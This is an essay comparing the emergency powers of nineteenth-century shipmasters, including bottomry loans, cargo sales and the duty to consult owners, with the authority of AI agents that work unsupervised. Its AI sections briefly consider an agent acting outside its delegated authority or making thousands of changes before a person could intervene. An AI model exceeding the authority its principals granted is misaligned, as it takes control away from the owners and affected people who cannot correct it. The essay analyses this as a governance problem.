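# Shipmasters' emergency powers as a model for limiting the authority of AI agents

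## Who was the shipmaster, and why compare an AI agent to him?

A shipmaster, or master, is the person in command of a merchant ship. In the age of sail, the master also acted for the shipowners in business matters away from the home port. He hired crew, bought stores, ordered repairs and often found the next cargo. In an emergency, admiralty law, which governs ships and trade by sea, also allowed him to borrow against the ship, pledge the cargo and even sell part of it without the consent of the owners of this property, who might not hear of it for months. Judges spent much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries working out when he had these powers and who bore the loss when he misused them.

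An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a payment account. People now leave agents to work unsupervised for long stretches, and sooner or later an agent will face a situation its instructions do not cover and have to decide whether to stop, wait for a reply, or act. The shipmaster's emergency powers are an old and well-recorded attempt to settle that question for a human agent in charge of other people's property.

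### The master far from home

Investors in a long voyage had little choice but to trust the shipmaster. i-law's *Agency*, a chapter of the handbook *Shipboard Management*, describes nineteenth-century ventures with no established communication and few trustworthy businessmen in the distant ports where ships loaded. The master had to secure the ship's release if creditors had it arrested, and raise the money to replace any gear that broke. He often had his own money in the voyage, which must have given investors more reason to trust him.

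The voyage of the brig *Aurora* shows how far a ship could get beyond its owners' reach. It left New York in July 1809 under Captain Owen Smith, who was to trade in Brazil and then collect a cargo in the South Sea islands for Canton or Manila, after which he could continue in that trade or try another. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *The Aurora* (1816), Smith dropped this plan at Port Jackson, the harbour of Sydney, where local merchants repaired and supplied the brig on credit. He hired it out to the same merchants for about a year of exploration and was jailed over debts. In July 1811 he gave them a bond on the ship at 9 per cent and sailed to Calcutta, where he signed another at 20 per cent, largely to pay off the first. He then sent the brig to Philadelphia under a new captain and stayed behind with the freight, the payment for carrying the goods, which the Calcutta merchants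 had given him in advance. The Court's account describes him as drinking heavily throughout and mentions no message from the owners. They refused to pay the Calcutta bond, and the Court sided with them because the lenders had not shown that the ship needed the money.

Smith was a bad master, and most were presumably better. But his owners, like most owners, had chosen a man and given him a plan, and they could do little more until a ship or a letter came back.

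### Ordinary authority and emergency authority

Lawyers sort an agent's authority by where it comes from. Express authority is what the principal, the person the agent acts for, has told the agent to do. Implied authority covers unstated steps that the agent reasonably believes the task requires. Apparent authority rests on what the principal has led an outsider to believe, and it can bind the principal even if the agent had no permission.

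*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates implied authority with an office assistant. At three in the afternoon, the employer gives the assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when other services cost $100 and $75. Because the document was urgent and the employer said nothing about cost, the assistant could reasonably believe that the employer consented, so the employer must cover the expense.

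Most of a master's everyday authority was implied by his appointment. In *The Aurora*, Justice Story called him "the confidential servant or agent of the owners" and held them to his lawful contracts for the ship's usual employment, repairs and supplies. Story reasoned that the owners had impliedly assented by appointing him, and that commerce could hardly work otherwise. A ship's chandler in Calcutta could write to New York to check the master's authority, but the ship could hardly wait months for the answer.

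Captain Frederick Barkman of the brig *Hope* had much narrower instructions. The Baltimore owners sent the brig to Montevideo in October 1835 and left a firm of merchants there to arrange its further work, while Barkman was only to navigate. At Valparaiso, on the far side of the continent, the company that had chartered the brig refused to continue the contract, saying the vessel was too old. Barkman advertised for other work and after about fifteen days agreed to carry copper ore from Chile to Swansea, in Wales. In *Naylor et al. v. Baltzell et al* (1841), a case in the federal Circuit Court for Maryland, Justice Taney found that maritime law gave Barkman the right to do this because of his circumstances, although under the common law of agency he had no such right and should have reported the refusal and waited for orders.

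Agency of necessity is authority to act for another person that arises from an emergency, without that person's consent. The master's most drastic powers depended on it. Parsons wrote in *The Law Of Contracts*, a nineteenth-century American treatise, that greater powers required greater need: a certain expediency justified repairs, a strong necessity justified pledging the ship, and only an extreme necessity justified selling it. Justice Story held in *The Draco* that a master who borrowed by virtue of his office could do so only for the needs of the ship, the cargo or the voyage, whereas an owner could pledge his ship for a loan and spend the money on anything he liked.

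### How a bottomry loan worked

Hypothecating property means pledging it as security for a debt without handing it over. A bottomry bond is a loan secured this way against the ship, and sometimes against the freight and cargo too. The borrower repays it only if the voyage ends safely. Suppose a master borrows 1,000 at 14 per cent to replace a mast. If the ship arrives, the lender collects 1,140. If it sinks with everything aboard, the lender collects nothing and cannot pursue the owners for the money.

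The 14 per cent is a charge for the whole voyage, however long it takes, and much of it pays for the risk. If the probability of total loss is *p*, the lender's expected return is 1,140 × (1 − *p*), which equals the 1,000 he lent when *p* is about 12.3 per cent. He would therefore break even if about one ship in eight were lost. A stranger in a foreign port could lend on these terms by judging the ship, the voyage and the master's reason for borrowing, without knowing whether a shipowner in Baltimore was honest or solvent.

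Real bonds defined loss more precisely. In *Insurance Co. v. Gossler* (1878), Justice Clifford considered the case of the bark *Frances*, which ran into a hurricane while carrying sugar from Java to Boston. The master cut away the masts to save the vessel and reached Singapore, where he had neither funds nor credit. He borrowed at 27.5 per cent, pledging the ship, freight and cargo. The debt fell due within three days of safe arrival, before anyone could land the cargo. The lenders agreed to bear an "utter loss" of the vessel but kept a claim on whatever survived.

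The *Frances* then went ashore on Cape Cod. The lenders' agents rescued nearly half the sugar, and the insurers, who had already paid the cargo owners as if for a total loss, demanded the proceeds. The Supreme Court let the lenders keep the proceeds because their claim covered all the pledged property that still existed, even a wreck beyond repair.

A loan on the cargo, called respondentia, worked in much the same way. The lender's right to collect depended on which property the bond covered. If it covered only the ship, he collected when the ship arrived, even if all the cargo had gone overboard. If it also covered the goods, he could collect from any that reached port after the ship sank. When a master borrowed several times on one voyage, the latest lender was usually repaid first, on the theory that his loan had preserved the security for all the earlier ones.

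### Two sets of principals

The shipowners alone appointed the master, and the cargo owners had often never heard of him. This ordinarily mattered little, because his only duties toward their goods were to keep them safe and deliver them. Clifford described his role with respect to the cargo as that of a "mere depositary and common carrier".

In an emergency, a shipmaster could become the cargo owner's agent. In *Searle v. Scovell* (1819), the ship *Middlesex* had put into Fayal, in the Azores, unfit to continue, and its master hired another vessel to take the surviving cargo on to New York. The cargo owner offered to pay only the freight in the original contract, but the Chancellor of the New York Court of Chancery held the goods liable for the cost of the new ship. Drawing on an English Admiralty judgment, *The Gratitudine*, he reasoned that a master is normally a stranger to the cargo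 but that in a sudden emergency "the character of agent and supercargo is forced upon him". (A supercargo was a merchant's representative who travelled with the goods and managed their sale.) The Chancellor also cited the French jurist Émérigon, who wanted the master to do what the owners would presumably have done if they had been there.

So one man owed duties to two groups whose interests could conflict. Parsons held that he owed integrity, care and skill to everyone whose interests were under his charge, but that principle gives little help when saving the ship comes at the cargo owners' expense. On Barkman's voyage, for example, the *Hope* was so badly damaged rounding Cape Horn with the copper ore that it barely reached Pernambuco, in Brazil. Taney listed a master's three options at that point: send the ore on in another ship; repair his own, if necessary selling part of the cargo or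 pledging all of it to pay for the work; or abandon the voyage and ask the cargo owners for orders. Barkman repaired the *Hope*, and the evidence did not show that he had looked for another ship. He spent £3,150, more than twice what the brig was worth, and signed a bond for £3,780 on the ship, freight and ore together.

Nobody repaid the loan at Swansea, so the lender obtained a court sale, in which the brig fetched £600 and the ore about £3,400. The Liverpool merchants who owned the ore sued the shipowners for their loss, and Taney ruled against them. Yet he held that a master should deal with cargo as a "prudent and discreet owner" on the spot would. It is hard to believe that a Liverpool merchant at Pernambuco would have pledged his ore to repair that brig.

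### The likeness to an AI agent, and its limits

An AI agent that runs overnight is in something like Barkman's position. Somebody has delegated power to it, perhaps passwords, a budget and the right to change files, but its instructions are necessarily incomplete. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a user who gives an agent $100,000 to invest and a few months to earn $1 million through an online retail platform. The agent must use discretion because the user has not specified the platform, the type of transactions, the customers or the marketing. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likens the authority a principal spells out to a specification in computer science, with implied authority filling the gaps. The agent may then face something nobody foresaw, such as a supplier's website failing or a bill falling due while the user is asleep. People judge its choice afterwards, using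 records and knowing the outcome, much as the judges did with Smith and Barkman. We would need evidence beyond this analogy to know what AI agents actually do at such moments.

The cargo owners also have counterparts. When a company sets an agent to work on its customer database, the customers have had no say in choosing it. On the related question of control, *AI Agents are not ready* argues that human agency joins one principal to one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves. The master is a closer comparison than an office assistant because he too answered to more than one party, but the comparison is still loose. The company that trains a model does a great deal to shape its behavior, whereas cargo owners had no part in forming the master's habits.

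An AI agent differs from a shipmaster most plainly in what it stands to lose and how quickly it can ask for instructions. A master might have his own money in the voyage, and custom could give him primage, a percentage of the freight. He needed a good reputation to get his next ship, and a bad decision could drown him. An AI agent has no property, no career and no fear of death. A human agent who spends $50 beyond his authority may have to repay it himself, as *AI Agents and the Law* explains, but software has no money of its own. Desai and Riedl conclude that rules which discipline agents through penalties do not work on software, though they also argue that technical interfaces can confine a program more firmly than the law confines a person. However, *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on delegating work to AI, warns that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete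 one. The most important difference is that communication is now cheap and nearly instant. By 1879 the federal court in *The Julia Blake* would not let a master pledge cargo without first contacting its owner where that was practicable, and an AI agent can almost always send a message. The comparison is therefore strongest when the agent asks for instructions and nobody answers in time.

Other writers have drawn on some of this law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) borrows ship arrest, which lets a claimant sue the vessel itself when its owner is out of reach, and suggests a similar status for AI agents that have outlived their creators. Ship arrest helps an injured person who cannot find the owner, whereas the master's powers concern what an agent may do when he cannot reach the owner himself. Kolt works from the general law of agency, as do Desai and Riedl. An opinion piece in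 Undark (2026) proposes an "authority envelope" that would set what an agent may do and when it must stop or refer back to its owner. Blycha, Myint and colleagues, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), ask how the law applies when an AI agent acts outside its authority, or in a way that neither its principal nor its deployer could foresee.

No published work appears to go through the master's emergency powers and test them against AI agents. The parallels between a master out of reach and an agent running unattended, and between cargo owners and people whose data an agent handles, therefore seem to be new, as do the rule-by-rule comparisons based on them. An earlier version of Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent at common law, so the maritime cases can suggest rules for these systems but do not already govern them.

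## What counted as an emergency that widened a master's powers?

A master needed what English and American judges called necessity before he could pledge or sell anything. A real need had to arise on the voyage, he had to have no better way of meeting it, he had to act honestly, and he had to do what a prudent owner would have done in his place. A storm alone did not meet this test. Parsons wrote that the more drastic the act, the greater the need had to be.

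### The parts of the test

Story held in *The Draco* that the need had to be that of the ship, the cargo or the voyage. In *The Edward Albro*, an American court went through a bottomry bond item by item. It allowed the survey and repairs, the stevedore's bill for loading cargo, the butcher's bill and the previous master's funeral. It rejected cab hire, liquor, luxuries, and a set of scales and weights that nobody had shown the ship needed.

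An emergency could widen a master's powers even if the ship's own people had caused it, though the ship could still be liable for the damage. In *Astsrup v. Lewy* (1884), a bark was carrying iron rails and rags from Libau, on the Baltic, to New York. Its bottom sank several inches at sea because the loaders had put too many rails amidships, and it put into Cowes, on the Isle of Wight, leaking. Surveyors condemned the damaged rags as unfit to go on, and the rags were auctioned. Judge Brown let the sale stand but held the ship liable for the water damage, since bad loading had caused the leak.

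Brown described the master's authority as "limited by the nature and extent of the necessity", so a master who needed $500 for sails had no authority to borrow $5,000. He also had to consider the alternatives, which varied with the trade. In *The Bridgewater* (1878), the federal District Court for eastern Michigan noted that voyages on the Great Lakes were short, harbours plentiful and telegraph offices close by. It held that a master there could sell cargo only if he would otherwise have to throw it overboard and lose it entirely.

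A master could sell his ship in an emergency only if he acted honestly and the sale was necessary. In *The Sarah Ann* (1835), Justice Story, sitting in the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts, held that good faith and best judgment were not enough to support a sale. The buyers also had to prove a "moral necessity", meaning that the danger had made selling an urgent duty. In *The Amelie* (1867), the U.S. Supreme Court likewise required both good faith and necessity, and told judges and juries to watch the master's conduct closely because he could so easily abuse the power.

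Judges tested a master's choice by comparing it with what a prudent owner would do. Taney had used this test for cargo in the case of the *Hope*, and Story used it for ships. In *The Julia Blake* (1883), Chief Justice Waite applied a strict version of the test. A master could do what the owner ought to do if he were present, but not everything the owner "might do if he chose". The master therefore could not gamble the ship on a long shot or sell it on a whim, as an owner was free to do.

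### *The Gratitudine* and the cargo owner's benefit

These rules were hardest to justify when the master used one person's goods to repair another person's ship. Lawyers had once supposed that he could never pledge cargo to finance a voyage, "whatever the necessity might be", as Justice Clifford recalled in the *Frances* case. Sir William Scott, the English Admiralty judge who later became Lord Stowell, settled the matter in *The Gratitudine* (1801). The ship needed repairs in a foreign port, and its master had pledged the cargo to pay for them.

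The argument against the pledge was that cargo could not be used as security for repairs to a ship. This argument clearly has force, because a merchant pays freight for the use of a seaworthy vessel, and the shipowner keeps the new mast after the goods are unloaded.

Scott replied that the argument wrongly assumed that work on the ship could never be done for the cargo. Repairs might help the ship more directly and still serve "the preservation and conveyance of the cargo". In the passage that Waite quoted in *The Julia Blake*, Scott traced the master's authority to "the prospect of the benefit to the proprietor". If repairs offered the cargo owner no such prospect, the master could not bind the cargo.

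Suppose a cargo would fetch £2,000 in the port of refuge and £6,000 at its destination, and no other ship is available. The damaged ship has no credit left, and finishing the repairs will cost £1,500, including the lender's interest. If the master pledges the cargo to borrow the money, its owner ends up with £4,500 instead of £2,000 even if the whole debt falls on the cargo, so the pledge is in his interest. If another ship would carry the goods for £500, the owner could have £5,500, and the pledge would cost him £1,000 for the shipowner's convenience. The repairs are equally useful to the ship in both cases, but the master has a good reason to pledge the cargo only in the first.

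Scott required only a prospect of benefit, so a pledge that made sense in port did not become improper because the ship later sank. But the prospect had to be real, and Justice Washington held in *Ross v. The Ship Active* that the need must concern the success of the voyage and not just the shipowner's interest. The merchants who lost their copper ore to the lender on the *Hope* might have had a good argument on this ground. Taney said that to recover on the bond, the lender had to prove the repairs were necessary, but nobody appeared for the cargo at Swansea to make him do so.

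In *The Gratitudine*, Scott also held that when a master sold one owner's goods to pay for repairs, "all must finally contribute". Story, in *The Packet*, called such a sale a compulsory loan for everyone's benefit and compared it to throwing goods overboard to lighten a ship. An owner who lost his goods for the common good had a claim on the others, whether the loss happened at sea or on shore. This is the principle of general average, under which everyone with a stake in the voyage shares a loss deliberately incurred to save it.

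### From the only possible act to the best apparent one

Some judges described necessity in terms that hardly any master could have met. In *Hall v. Franklin Insurance Company*, a Massachusetts court described a necessity "which leaves no alternative" and puts a person under positive compulsion to act. Taken literally, this would have abolished the power to sell, because a master can always do nothing and let the ship break up. Saltonstall, the lawyer for the buyers of the *Sarah Ann*, made much the same point when he asked the Supreme Court to construe the Massachusetts language reasonably, "or no sale would ever be necessary".

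The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Britain's colonies, gave the best-known statement of the more generous reading in *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872). Sir Montague Smith said that if circumstances had placed a man under a duty to act for someone else, and he took the course that a "wise and prudent man" would judge to be apparently the best for that person, it was "in a mercantile sense, necessary to take it".

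The difference matters when a master has more than one option. A master with wet cotton in a port of refuge, for example, could dry it, store it, send it on or sell it. Because selling is not the only possible course, a sale would look unlawful on the Massachusetts wording. Under Smith's test, he compares what each course would probably leave the owner and takes the best. His choice can be lawful even if it turns out to be wrong, because Smith asked which course was *apparently* best.

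Smith was mostly putting into words what other judges had already been doing, which was comparing the courses open to the master. Thirty-seven years earlier, Story had asked what a reasonably prudent owner would have ordered "acting upon the pressure of the occasion". The Supreme Court said in *The Amelie* that selling a ship became necessary when "nothing better can be done" for those concerned, and Judge Blatchford upheld the sale of another damaged vessel on the same ground in *The Herald*.

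Yet *The Amelie* also warns that a sale could not rest on expediency, which seems to conflict with Smith's standard of the wise and prudent man. The two can be reconciled because Smith's sentence begins with circumstances that have already forced a duty to act on the man. The standard then helps to choose among the available courses. It does not let a master improve on an owner's plans whenever he sees a good bargain. Brown read the law this way in 1884, when he cited *Morse* among his authorities for the rule that a master who could easily consult the owner had to do so before selling.

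The House of Lords later cited Smith's words in a medical case, *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1990), when it considered whether doctors could sterilise a woman who lacked the mental capacity to consent.

### A ladder of powers

The master's emergency powers can be ranked roughly by how much an owner stood to lose. The owner risked least when the master bought supplies or repairs on the owner's credit, because he kept his ship and could dispute the bill. Pledging the ship as security was riskier. The owner kept the ship if he paid the debt, but otherwise a court could order it sold, as happened with the *Hope*.

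Pledging the cargo ranked a step higher, though it worked in the same way. Waite explained that courts would ordinarily be stricter about the cargo because the master was only "the involuntary agent" of the cargo's owner. Selling part of the cargo ranked above pledging it, and left the owner with a claim for money in place of his goods. Selling the ship ranked highest, because it always ended the owner's title and usually the voyage too.

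Masters did not have to exhaust each lesser power before using a greater one. In 1844 the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts, in *Pope et al. v. Nickerson et al*, considered the schooner *Annawan*, which was carrying fruit and wine from Malaga to Philadelphia when bad weather forced it into Bermuda. The master first sold the damaged cargo to pay for some of the repairs, presumably because spoiled fruit would be worth no more in Philadelphia. He then covered the rest with a bond on the ship, freight and cargo.

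#### Pledging cargo: *The Karnak*

The *Karnak* left Galveston for Liverpool on Christmas Eve 1866 with 720 bales of cotton. Bad weather damaged it, and its master, George Locke, put into Bermuda and ran up heavy bills for repairs and supplies. At first he relied on ordinary credit, and nobody promised the tradesmen a bond. But Bermuda law let unpaid creditors arrest the ship, so by the time the repairs were finished Locke needed money to pay them and leave. He wrote to the agent for the ship and cargo and received no answer in the time a reply should have taken. He then borrowed against the ship, freight and cotton together.

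The shipowners did not contest the bond, and the sale of the ship raised far less than the debt. The cotton's owners kept contesting it because their goods would have to cover the shortfall. In *The Karnak* (1869), the Privy Council held that the circumstances justified pledging the cotton as well as the ship and freight. It treated necessity as something to be proved by ordinary evidence, and gave the word a meaning similar to its meaning in other branches of law. The judges sided with the cotton's owners only on the part of the freight they had paid before the voyage began, which the master could not pledge because nobody still owed it.

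#### Selling a ship in port: *The Amelie*

The judges required much more when a master sold his ship. The *Amelie*, a Dutch vessel, left Surinam for Boston, soon got into trouble from lightning and heavy seas, and barely reached Port-au-Prince. Two captains appointed by the Dutch consul inspected the outside and found damage. After the master had spent $800 or $1,000 on repairs, the crew moved some cargo and found more damage. Five surveyors then recommended temporary repairs that would take about a month, but when the carpenters opened one side of the hull, they found that its timbers were broken.

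The consul ordered a third survey, by three captains and the agents of the New York underwriters and of Lloyd's. They reported that Port-au-Prince had no dock, no competent ship's carpenters and no suitable timber. They thought that even with materials, repairs would take at least four months and cost more than the repaired ship would be worth. All five advised selling it. The master auctioned the vessel, and a man named Riviere bought it for $407 in gold.

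Riviere patched up the ship and sent it to Boston, where Fitz, a merchant who owned some of the cargo, had the ship seized. The master had sold part of Fitz's goods in Port-au-Prince for $2,441 and never accounted for the money. Fitz's lawyers argued that the master had stolen most of the money, that it could have paid for repairs, and that such a dishonest man could not have sold the ship in good faith.

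The Supreme Court upheld the sale. Justice Davis held that a master in port with a disabled ship should never sell it without first getting advice from skilled, disinterested people who had fully surveyed it. This master had done so, and Davis thought he would have been at fault if he had repaired the ship despite their report. The opinion does not address the missing $2,441. Because the master had pocketed the proceeds of another sale, his own word that he had acted honestly in this one was weak evidence, and the surveyors' evidence must have mattered a great deal.

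Davis also ruled that a proper sale gave the buyer a title free of every earlier claim. He reasoned that no sensible person would pay full value in Port-au-Prince for a ship that unknown creditors might seize in Boston. The claims passed to the sale money instead. Fitz's lawyers had pointed out that this money went straight to the master, and that a fraudulent captain could make it disappear much more easily than a ship. This strong objection helps explain why judges insisted on so much evidence before a sale that nobody could reverse.

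#### Selling a ship on the beach: *The Sarah Ann*

In March 1828 the brig *Sarah Ann*, carrying rice and cotton from Savannah to Boston, ran aground on a sandy beach on Nantucket. The crew, and then a local wreck-master with twenty men, tried to haul it off with anchors and cables but failed. They threw the deck cargo overboard and tried again, but the wind and surf drove the brig further up the beach. After unloading the hold, the master auctioned the hull for $127. He also sold the sails, spars and rigging, which were already on shore, for $422.40. The buyers soon floated the brig off and had it repaired.

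The insurers, who had acquired the owners' rights in a settlement, sued to recover the vessel in 1834. They lost before Story and appealed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Sarah Ann* (1839), Justice Wayne wrote that a master could sell a ship only in "extreme necessity". The ship had to be in such danger that competent people thought it probably could not be saved. The master had to get the best information he could and act for the benefit of everyone concerned. His power to sell depended on whether the owners or insurers could hear of the danger and send directions before the ship was likely to be lost, not on whether he was in a foreign country.

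The ruling on the sails and rigging is harder to accept, because used sails could surely have waited a week for the insurers' instructions. The gear was safe on shore and the insurers were in Boston. Their lawyer said that the mail could have brought instructions in two days, while Saltonstall put it closer to a week. Wayne answered that the gear was presumably damaged, would lose value every day and could never serve the brig again, so a master with "sound discretion" might sell it. This standard is looser than the one he had just set for the hull.

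### Judging the master afterwards

A judge who knows that the buyers got the *Sarah Ann* afloat may find it hard to believe that the brig was ever in serious danger. And if necessity depends on what a hypothetical prudent owner would have done, the master of a stranded ship can hardly predict how a court will rule six years later.

Story accepted that the rescue was strong evidence against the sale, but he would not let it decide the case. A vessel in an apparently hopeless position might escape through luck, he said, so judges had to look at "the state of things, as it was at the time of the sale". He considered where the brig lay, the time of year, the likelihood of storms and the cost of another attempt. A storm arrived a few hours after the buyers floated the brig, and several witnesses thought it would have destroyed her if she had still been on the beach.

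The figures support him. Wayne found that, of the vessels stranded on that beach, five were lost for every one saved. The buyers spent $2,494.67, including the price of the hull, and sold the brig in Boston for $2,736.41, a profit of about $242. Had the owners kept the hull and done the same work themselves, they would have come out about $369 ahead. A one-in-six chance of $369 is worth about $61, before counting any money wasted on a failed attempt, and the auction brought $127. This calculation is rough, since the other wrecks may have been in better or worse positions. But Saltonstall argued similarly that the price itself was evidence. Several groups of Nantucket men had formed to bid, and people who knew the beach would not pay more.

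Davis took the same view of the *Amelie*, which went on from Boston to England through much bad weather without showing any weakness. He said that its survival might show that the surveyors were mistaken, but that the master still had a duty to follow their advice when he had no evidence against it. In any case, Davis did not think they were mistaken. Riviere had spent about $2,102 in gold on buying and repairing the ship, and Davis held that the $2,138 it fetched in Boston would not repay him, presumably because it was paid in depreciated paper money.

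Judges gave some weight to later events. In *Hall v. Franklin Insurance Company*, as Saltonstall told the Supreme Court in *The Sarah Ann*, a ship sailing from Boston to New Orleans struck the Florida coast, got free and reached Key West. It was not leaking and could have stayed there safely while the master sent word to Boston. He sold it instead, and it then sailed to Boston under the same master without repairs. The Massachusetts court refused to accept that the sale was necessary. The uneventful voyage home was good evidence of the ship's condition when he sold it.

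So a master could be fairly sure of his powers at either extreme, on an exposed beach in March or in a safe harbour with a sound hull. Between those extremes, the outcome could depend heavily on the experts he consulted. The insurers of the *Sarah Ann* feared that this would make fraud hard to detect, because necessity would rest more on the opinions of the master and his witnesses than on simple facts. Judging by appearances does not remove that worry, since a dishonest master has some control over what other people see. The courts guarded against fraud mainly by looking for advisers the master had not chosen. The court in *The Henry* called a survey under oath highly important, if not indispensable, to prove that a sale was honest and necessary, and in *The Amelie* the Dutch consul ordered the surveys.

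## When did a master have to ask first?

A master could borrow against his ship only if it needed the money. From the 1850s, English judges also required him to ask the owner first if he could. If he did not, the lender lost his security.

The idea of asking first was much older. In *The Eureka* (1875), Judge Lowell of the federal District Court for Massachusetts cited the Laws of Oléron, a medieval sea code. Under that code, a master who ran out of money in port had to "send in haste into his country for money". But he was not to lose time over it, and he could sell some of the merchants' wine or other goods to keep the ship supplied. Even then, the duty seems to have depended on how long an answer would take.

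### The English rule

The *Bonaparte*, a Swedish schooner, left Gothenburg for Hull in November 1848 with iron and timber, but bad weather drove it back to the Swedish coast. The shipowners, who lived about sixty miles from the port of repair, told the master that they had no cash and that he should borrow against the ship and its cargo. He raised about £393 at 15 per cent. The owners of the iron, who lived in Hull, refused to pay. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the Privy Council held that the master had to communicate with them before pledging their goods, because an answer could have come from England without much inconvenience. It still upheld the loan because someone had written to Hull on his behalf.

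Dr Stephen Lushington, the Admiralty judge whose decisions went to the Privy Council on appeal, opposed this rule for years. According to Lowell, he said more than once that he had not known of any such law, for ship or cargo, until his superiors told him of it. He had some support, because the Lord Chancellor had said in 1847 that no law required a master to notify even the shipowner.

The Privy Council answered him in *The Hamburg* (1864), another case about pledged cargo. Sir John Coleridge said the rule was not new. A master became the cargo owner's agent only because something had to be done and nobody present had authority to decide what. If the owner could give his own orders, that necessity did not arise. On this view, necessity includes being unable to ask the owner, so a master who could have telegraphed cannot prove necessity, however badly his ship was damaged.

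In 1870, Chief Justice Drake of the U.S. Court of Claims quoted the next step of Coleridge's argument. Coleridge reasoned that a master must sometimes have had to communicate with the cargo owner, since nobody could seriously defend the view that he never did. He imagined a cargo with one owner, known to the master and living near the port. The post was quick and reliable, the goods would keep, and the loan was so large that the cargo would certainly have to help repay it. The master plainly had to ask in that case, but not if all these facts were reversed. In cases between these extremes, he had to ask if he could reasonably expect a reply soon enough, given the ship's situation, that waiting would do no serious harm.

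Coleridge rejected the objection that requiring masters to contact the owners first would scare off lenders and leave ships in distress without money. He replied that someone about to lend a large sum could easily ask the master whether he had written to the owners, whereas the owners could not protect themselves unless somebody told them. He thought trade would benefit if the rule discouraged careless or fraudulent loans. In *Kleinwort v Cassa Marittima* (1877), the Privy Council stated plainly that a master could not pledge the ship without communicating with its owner if communication was practicable, and that he had still less right to pledge the cargo without communicating with the cargo's owner.

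### American doubts

Judge Lowell was not convinced. The master of the *Eureka*, which had put into Cape Town leaking, pledged both ship and cargo for a loan to repair her. He kept the shipowners fully informed but never wrote to the cargo's owners. Lowell observed that American masters had been pledging their ships for years, often when they could easily have given notice, and that hardly any judge had objected. Failure to notify the owners also mattered less to a lender under American law, because anyone who paid for necessary repairs had a claim on the ship even without a bond. At worst, he would lose the bond's high interest. Lowell knew of no American decision that required a separate message to the cargo's owners, so he had evidently missed Drake's decision from five years earlier.

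Lowell's better argument was about proof. The cargo owners wanted to win if the ship had spent longer in port than a letter and its reply took, which from Cape Town was three months. Lowell thought this test unfair to the master. The judge needed to know whether the master had expected to stay that long, what he would have risked by waiting, and when he first saw that he would need a bond. This master had apparently hoped that selling some damaged sugar would cover his bills. Lowell upheld most of the bond, and said that even the English cases would not have required him to set it aside. He left the general question open, but said he did not expect maritime law to adopt "any rigid and arbitrary test of an agent's good faith and prudent action".

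He was surely right about the two numbers. A master who expects to sail in a fortnight has no reason to send a letter that needs three months, and blaming him because the repairs took longer than expected would be hindsight. But this argument concerns how to apply the rule in *The Hamburg*, which already depended on what a master could reasonably expect. It does not show that a master was free to ignore the cargo owners when he could expect an answer in time.

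### The same rule with a telegraph

The wording of the duty hardly changed as communications improved. Chief Justice Marshall said early in the nineteenth century that a master could pledge his ship where the owner could not be consulted "without endangering or retarding the voyage". The rule in the Laws of Oléron and *The Hamburg* is much the same. None of these versions mentions a particular means of communication, so the master lost some of his power each time a faster one came into use, without anyone having to amend the rule.

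Steamships had already begun to do this. The schooner *Othello*, carrying arms and ammunition for the U.S. government from North Carolina to New York, put into St Thomas, in the Danish West Indies, on 12 December 1865. On 25 January the master pledged the ship, freight and cargo for a loan of $15,535 in gold at 12 per cent, without first writing to the government. A letter about the ship's arrival had reached the army quartermaster in New York within sixteen days. At that speed a question and its answer would have taken about 32 days, and the master was in port for 44. Drake held that he should have tried to ask. Lowell would have asked when the master first knew he would need the loan, but Drake did not.

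The telegraph cut the time a master needed to consult a distant owner from weeks to hours, but some lawyers were slow to take this into account. In the late 1860s the steamer *Circassian* went to Antwerp to open a new line to New York. Its owner, William Salem of New York, was insolvent, and one of his creditors had the ship seized for a private debt shortly before it was due to sail with passengers and mail. The ship's agents guaranteed the debt, the master gave them a bottomry bond, and the steamer left on the advertised day. When the agents sued on the bond, their lawyers called the idea that the master should have consulted Salem "quite destitute of plausibility", because Salem was in New York and the master was in Antwerp.

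In *The Circassian* (1869), Judge Benedict of the District Court, E.D. New York, held a whole bond void because the master had not asked before borrowing. Ten years earlier the master might have had a good excuse, but somebody had telegraphed New York to announce the ship's arrival and could have used the same cable to ask about the loan. Benedict voided the bond even though he said the agents had a strong case in fairness. Their charges were reasonable, nobody suggested collusion, and he was inclined to think the emergency great enough to justify borrowing.

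A telegram could have been useful even though Salem could not pay his debts. Benedict reasoned that the rule places almost no burden on an honest master and makes fraud harder. An owner who hears of a loan in advance may also know things the master does not, such as whether the debt is genuine. The argument is strongest when messages are cheap, and by 1869 a telegram between Antwerp and New York was cheap enough to use for announcing a ship's arrival.

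In *The Giulio* (District Court, E.D. New York, 1885), the master had been in touch with the shipowner while his bark lay at Tarragona, Spain. A telegram would have reached the owner at once, and a letter in five days. The master never mentioned that he meant to borrow against the ship, so the court held the bond void against ship and freight.

Lowell noticed that in both the first English decision on the duty to ask first, *The Oriental* (1851), and the only American one he knew of, *The Circassian*, the master was in contact with the shipowner by telegraph. This may explain why Lushington thought the duty was an invention, though it had medieval roots. For most of its history it had seldom applied, because a master in trouble was usually too far from home to ask the owner.

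### The *Julia Blake*

The brigantine *Julia Blake* left Rio de Janeiro for New York at the end of March 1876 carrying 582 logs of rosewood. In early May its rigging parted and both masts came down. The master, Abram Knowlton, wrote to the shipowner, Peter Blake of Nova Scotia, that he had met heavy weather and cut the masts away to save the ship. The lender's lawyers later conceded that the masts and rigging were rotten and had fallen in fair weather.

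Knowlton reached St Thomas on 27 May. He had a letter of instructions from James Mee, who had shipped the wood from Rio. Knowlton was to use the firm of Lamb & Co. if he had to stop at St Thomas, and to deliver the cargo to Winthrop Cunningham & Sons of Philadelphia, who owned most of it. He tried several other merchants before he went to Lamb & Co., and he told them he had lost his papers.

On 29 May he telegraphed Blake that the ship was dismasted and leaking and that a survey would follow by post. Neither he nor Lamb & Co. telegraphed Mee or the Cunninghams. Lamb & Co. sent Mee a letter by steamer that took about six weeks to arrive, and the Cunninghams learned of the accident from a newspaper. Yet the telegraph worked between St Thomas and New York throughout the ship's stay. Until 21 July it also reached Rio, by way of New York, London, Lisbon and Pernambuco.

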